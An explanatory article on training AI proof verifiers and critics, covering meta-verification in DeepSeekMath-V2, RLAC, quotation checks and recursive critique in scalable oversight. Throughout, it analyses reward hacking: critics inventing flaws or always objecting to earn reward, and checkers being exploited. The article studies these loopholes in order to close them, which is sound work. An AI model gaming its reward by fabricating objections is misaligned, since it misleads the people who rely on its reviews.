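Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are harder to check because no program can run them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and then score it. A score of 1 means the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 means it is sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 means it is fatally flawed. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on the same scale, and their scores served as the correct answers.

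If the experts gave a proof the score $s$ and the verifier gave it $s'$, the verifier's first reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1-|s'-s|).$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer contains the required phrases and a score, and 0 otherwise.

This already discouraged the verifier from marking down sound proofs, since it received half the reward for scoring a perfect proof 0.5 and nothing for scoring it 0. The loophole mentioned earlier affected only flawed proofs, where a verifier could correctly give a score of 0.5, cite an imaginary error and still receive the full reward.

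Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with meta-verification. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to read the proof and the verifier's analysis, and to check whether the alleged flaws exist and justify the score. Its rating is 0 if all the alleged flaws are imaginary and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all real, or the verifier alleges none, the rating is 1, unless the score doesn't fit the findings or the analysis misstates something, in which case it is 0.5. The new reward multiplies all three parts:

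$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1-|s'-s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

For a proof worth 0.5, a correctly formatted report and a meta-verifier that makes no mistakes, the rewards are:

| Verifier's report | First reward | Meta-verifier's rating | New reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score 0.5, with the real error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0.5, with the real error and an imaginary one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
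| Score 0.5, with only an imaginary error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 0.5, with no error named | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 1, with no error named | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A verifier that suspects a flaw but can't find it now does better by naming no error than by inventing one. A fallible meta-verifier makes inventing an error the better choice only if it would accept more than half of such invented errors.

The meta-verifier doesn't lower its rating when the verifier misses a flaw, so missed flaws reduce the verifier's reward only through the gap between its score and the experts'. The new formula could therefore have made the verifier too lenient, but Shao and colleagues report that its scores remained as accurate as before.

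The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier. But training had rewarded the verifier for getting high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the rise may come from analyses that it rates higher but that are no more accurate. Ratings by mathematicians would have been stronger evidence. *CAPE* (2025), which uses the same formula, reports that verifiers invent issues 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% with it.

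The finished system provides some independent evidence. It revised its proofs repeatedly, stopping early if one passed 64 separate checks. Mathematicians then graded the best proofs and found that they completely solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. If each check had independently rejected sound proofs 5% of the time, a sound proof would have passed all 64 only about 4% of the time. The result shows that the trained verifier could approve a sound proof repeatedly, but it doesn't give a false rejection rate for ordinary proofs, because repeated checks share mistakes and the system had selected proofs that did well on them.

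*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also trains a proof verifier with a similar reward, and accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. The resulting system scored 82.1 on a version of F1, well above GPT-5.5. Requiring all eight approvals, like the committee veto described earlier, works only if the verifier rarely invents flaws.

*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies meta-verification to images. It found that checking where the critic drew a box around the alleged fault worked better than checking a written explanation, particularly when the training objectives were also kept separate. A box is easier to compare with a known answer than a paragraph is.

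At least one recent critic lacks this protection. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to judge whether a coding agent's work will pass its tests. The model earns 1 point for a correct yes or no and loses 1 for a wrong one, so a correct "no" earns full reward even if the objection behind it is invented.

### Paying only for a confirmed failure

In *RLAC* (2025), a generator model writes a biography or a program, and a critic names the one thing most likely to be wrong with it. An external validator then checks that claim. If the validator confirms the failure, the critic gets 1 point and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the generator gets the point.

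For biographies, the validator looks up the disputed fact in Wikipedia. For code, the critic supplies a test input, and the validator compares the program's output with a reference solution's. The generator and the critic both train on the results, so the generator learns to avoid the mistakes the critic finds, and the critic has to look for new ones.

This improved the generator with relatively few checks. When Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65% to 89%. Another method, which checked every fact, reached 87% but used 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for *RLAC*. On code, the average benchmark scores of two versions of a Qwen model rose from 50.8 to 53.2 and from 55.1 to 56.6. Another method that ran about 40 times as many tests reached 52.3 and 55.9.

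However, the critic still made many false objections. By the 16th round of training on biographies, about 60% of the facts it attacked were correct. On code, its detection rate (the share of its tests that exposed a real error) stayed above 39%, so well over half of its tests may have exposed none. Errors get harder to find as the generator improves, and a critic that did not train alongside the generator did worse. About 81% of the facts that critic attacked were correct, and its detection rate on code fell from 42% to 34%.

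The instructions require the critic to report one error in every piece of work, so if the biography has no errors, the critic has to object to a correct fact.

These false objections do little harm during training, because the validator rejects them and the generator scores the point. *RLAC* is therefore a good way to train a writer. But its critic would still raise many false objections when reviewing finished work, so anyone using it for that would need to keep the validator.

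The method also depends on the validator giving informative verdicts. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-4B, training with random verdicts reduced the share of correct facts from 61.9% to 60.7%, while training with the real validator raised it to 81.7%.

### Attacking a claim that nobody made

A validator can confirm that a claim is false without checking whether the work made it. Suppose a biography correctly says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, and the critic attacks the claim that he was born in New York. A system that only checked this claim against Wikipedia would find it false and reward the critic. *RLAC* guards against this by checking that the disputed fact appears in the sentence the critic cites.

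*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) adapts *RLAC* to questions about people, such as whether a speaker in a video is joking. The critic must quote the exact words it objects to and restate the claim they contain. A separate model then checks whether the restated claim matches the quotation, without judging whether the claim is true. Only claims that pass this check go to the validator.

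The validator sees the video and transcript, but not the answer under attack. Ong and colleagues also don't tell it that a critic chose the claim, because knowing this might bias it towards finding the claim unsupported. A designer could use the same precaution with any second agent that checks objections.

The adaptation served as a rival to the researchers' own method, and its results were mixed:

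| Test | Before training | Adapted *RLAC* | Ong and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People's intentions | 55.3 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Sentiment | 64.9 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Humour | 63.1 | 62.0 | 69.5 |
| Following a user's preferences | 44.7 | 55.3 | 75.4 |

These scores measure the model that answers the questions, so they don't show how many false objections the quotation check removed. The validator was also weaker than *RLAC*'s. An encyclopaedia can't settle whether a speaker was joking, so Ong and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model they were training. If that model mistakes sarcasm for praise, the validator may make the same mistake.

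The reward still favours objecting. A confirmed objection earns the critic 0.8 points, and the correct format earns another 0.2. A false objection in the correct format earns 0.2 points, while an empty reply earns nothing. The format has no option for reporting that every claim is supported, so the critic gains by objecting even if the validator never makes a mistake.

### Who checks the checker?

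Adding a checker creates a regress, because the checker may be wrong too. DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's analyses, rewarding it for using the right format and for giving ratings close to theirs. The same kind of reward created the original loophole, so the meta-verifier can give an analysis the right rating for an imaginary reason. A third model could check the meta-verifier's reasons, but that model would need a checker too.

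Shao and colleagues add only one extra level of checking. This may be enough, because only the meta-verifier's score enters the verifier's reward, so if the meta-verifier invents a reason but gives the right score, the reason does no direct harm. However, the verifier may learn to write analyses unlike those the mathematicians rated, which could make the meta-verifier's scores unreliable.

They also argue that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one and takes models fewer examples to learn. To find the bug in `pass_rate`, a critic has to think of a student with exactly the pass mark, but a checker can confirm it with a single run. Dismissing a false objection can take more work. If a critic reports a gap in a proof, the checker may have to complete the missing argument before it can tell that the gap is harmless. Even so, it has to examine only one step instead of the whole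 proof.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on 32 graduates. Some participants answered multiple-choice questions. Others read two of those answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. A third group read two answers and two critiques before answering. To control for the extra work behind each final answer, the researchers also took a majority vote among five people who had answered alone.

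| Task | Answering alone | After two answers | After two answers and two critiques | Vote of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% |

Accuracy rose at each level, and people generally took no longer. But the advantage over a simple vote ranged from 8.8 percentage points in mathematics to 1.6 in figure reasoning, a difference of one question out of 64. The participants were also choosing an answer rather than deciding whether an alleged flaw exists, so the results support the claim about meta-verification only indirectly.

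More levels of criticism didn't always help. When people judged each other's work, a third level raised accuracy again in both tasks that included one. When they judged AI-written work on harder mathematics problems, a third level lowered accuracy from 56% to 55% with a small model and from 70% to 66% with a larger one. Wen and colleagues also found that AI systems had notable difficulty criticising critiques, so a long chain of AI checkers could add more errors than it removes.

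The chain therefore has to end in something more reliable than another opinion, such as a test, a reference program or an expert's judgment. DeepSeek still needed experts after it automated much of the work. In its last two rounds of training, votes by the verifier and meta-verifier replaced human labels, and Shao and colleagues report that these automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments.

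*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training can tolerate mistakes from an inexpensive final checker. This is compatible with *RLAC* failing when verdicts were random, because such a checker can still be right much more often than chance.

The pattern of a checker's mistakes may matter more than their number. A critic has little to exploit if the checker wrongly accepts a random 5% of false objections, but if those 5% are all complaints about missing error handling, the critic can learn to make that complaint about everything. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* doesn't determine which errors cause which training outcomes. Developers can look for patterns in the checker's mistakes by having people review a random sample of accepted objections throughout training and by watching for types of objection that suddenly become more common.
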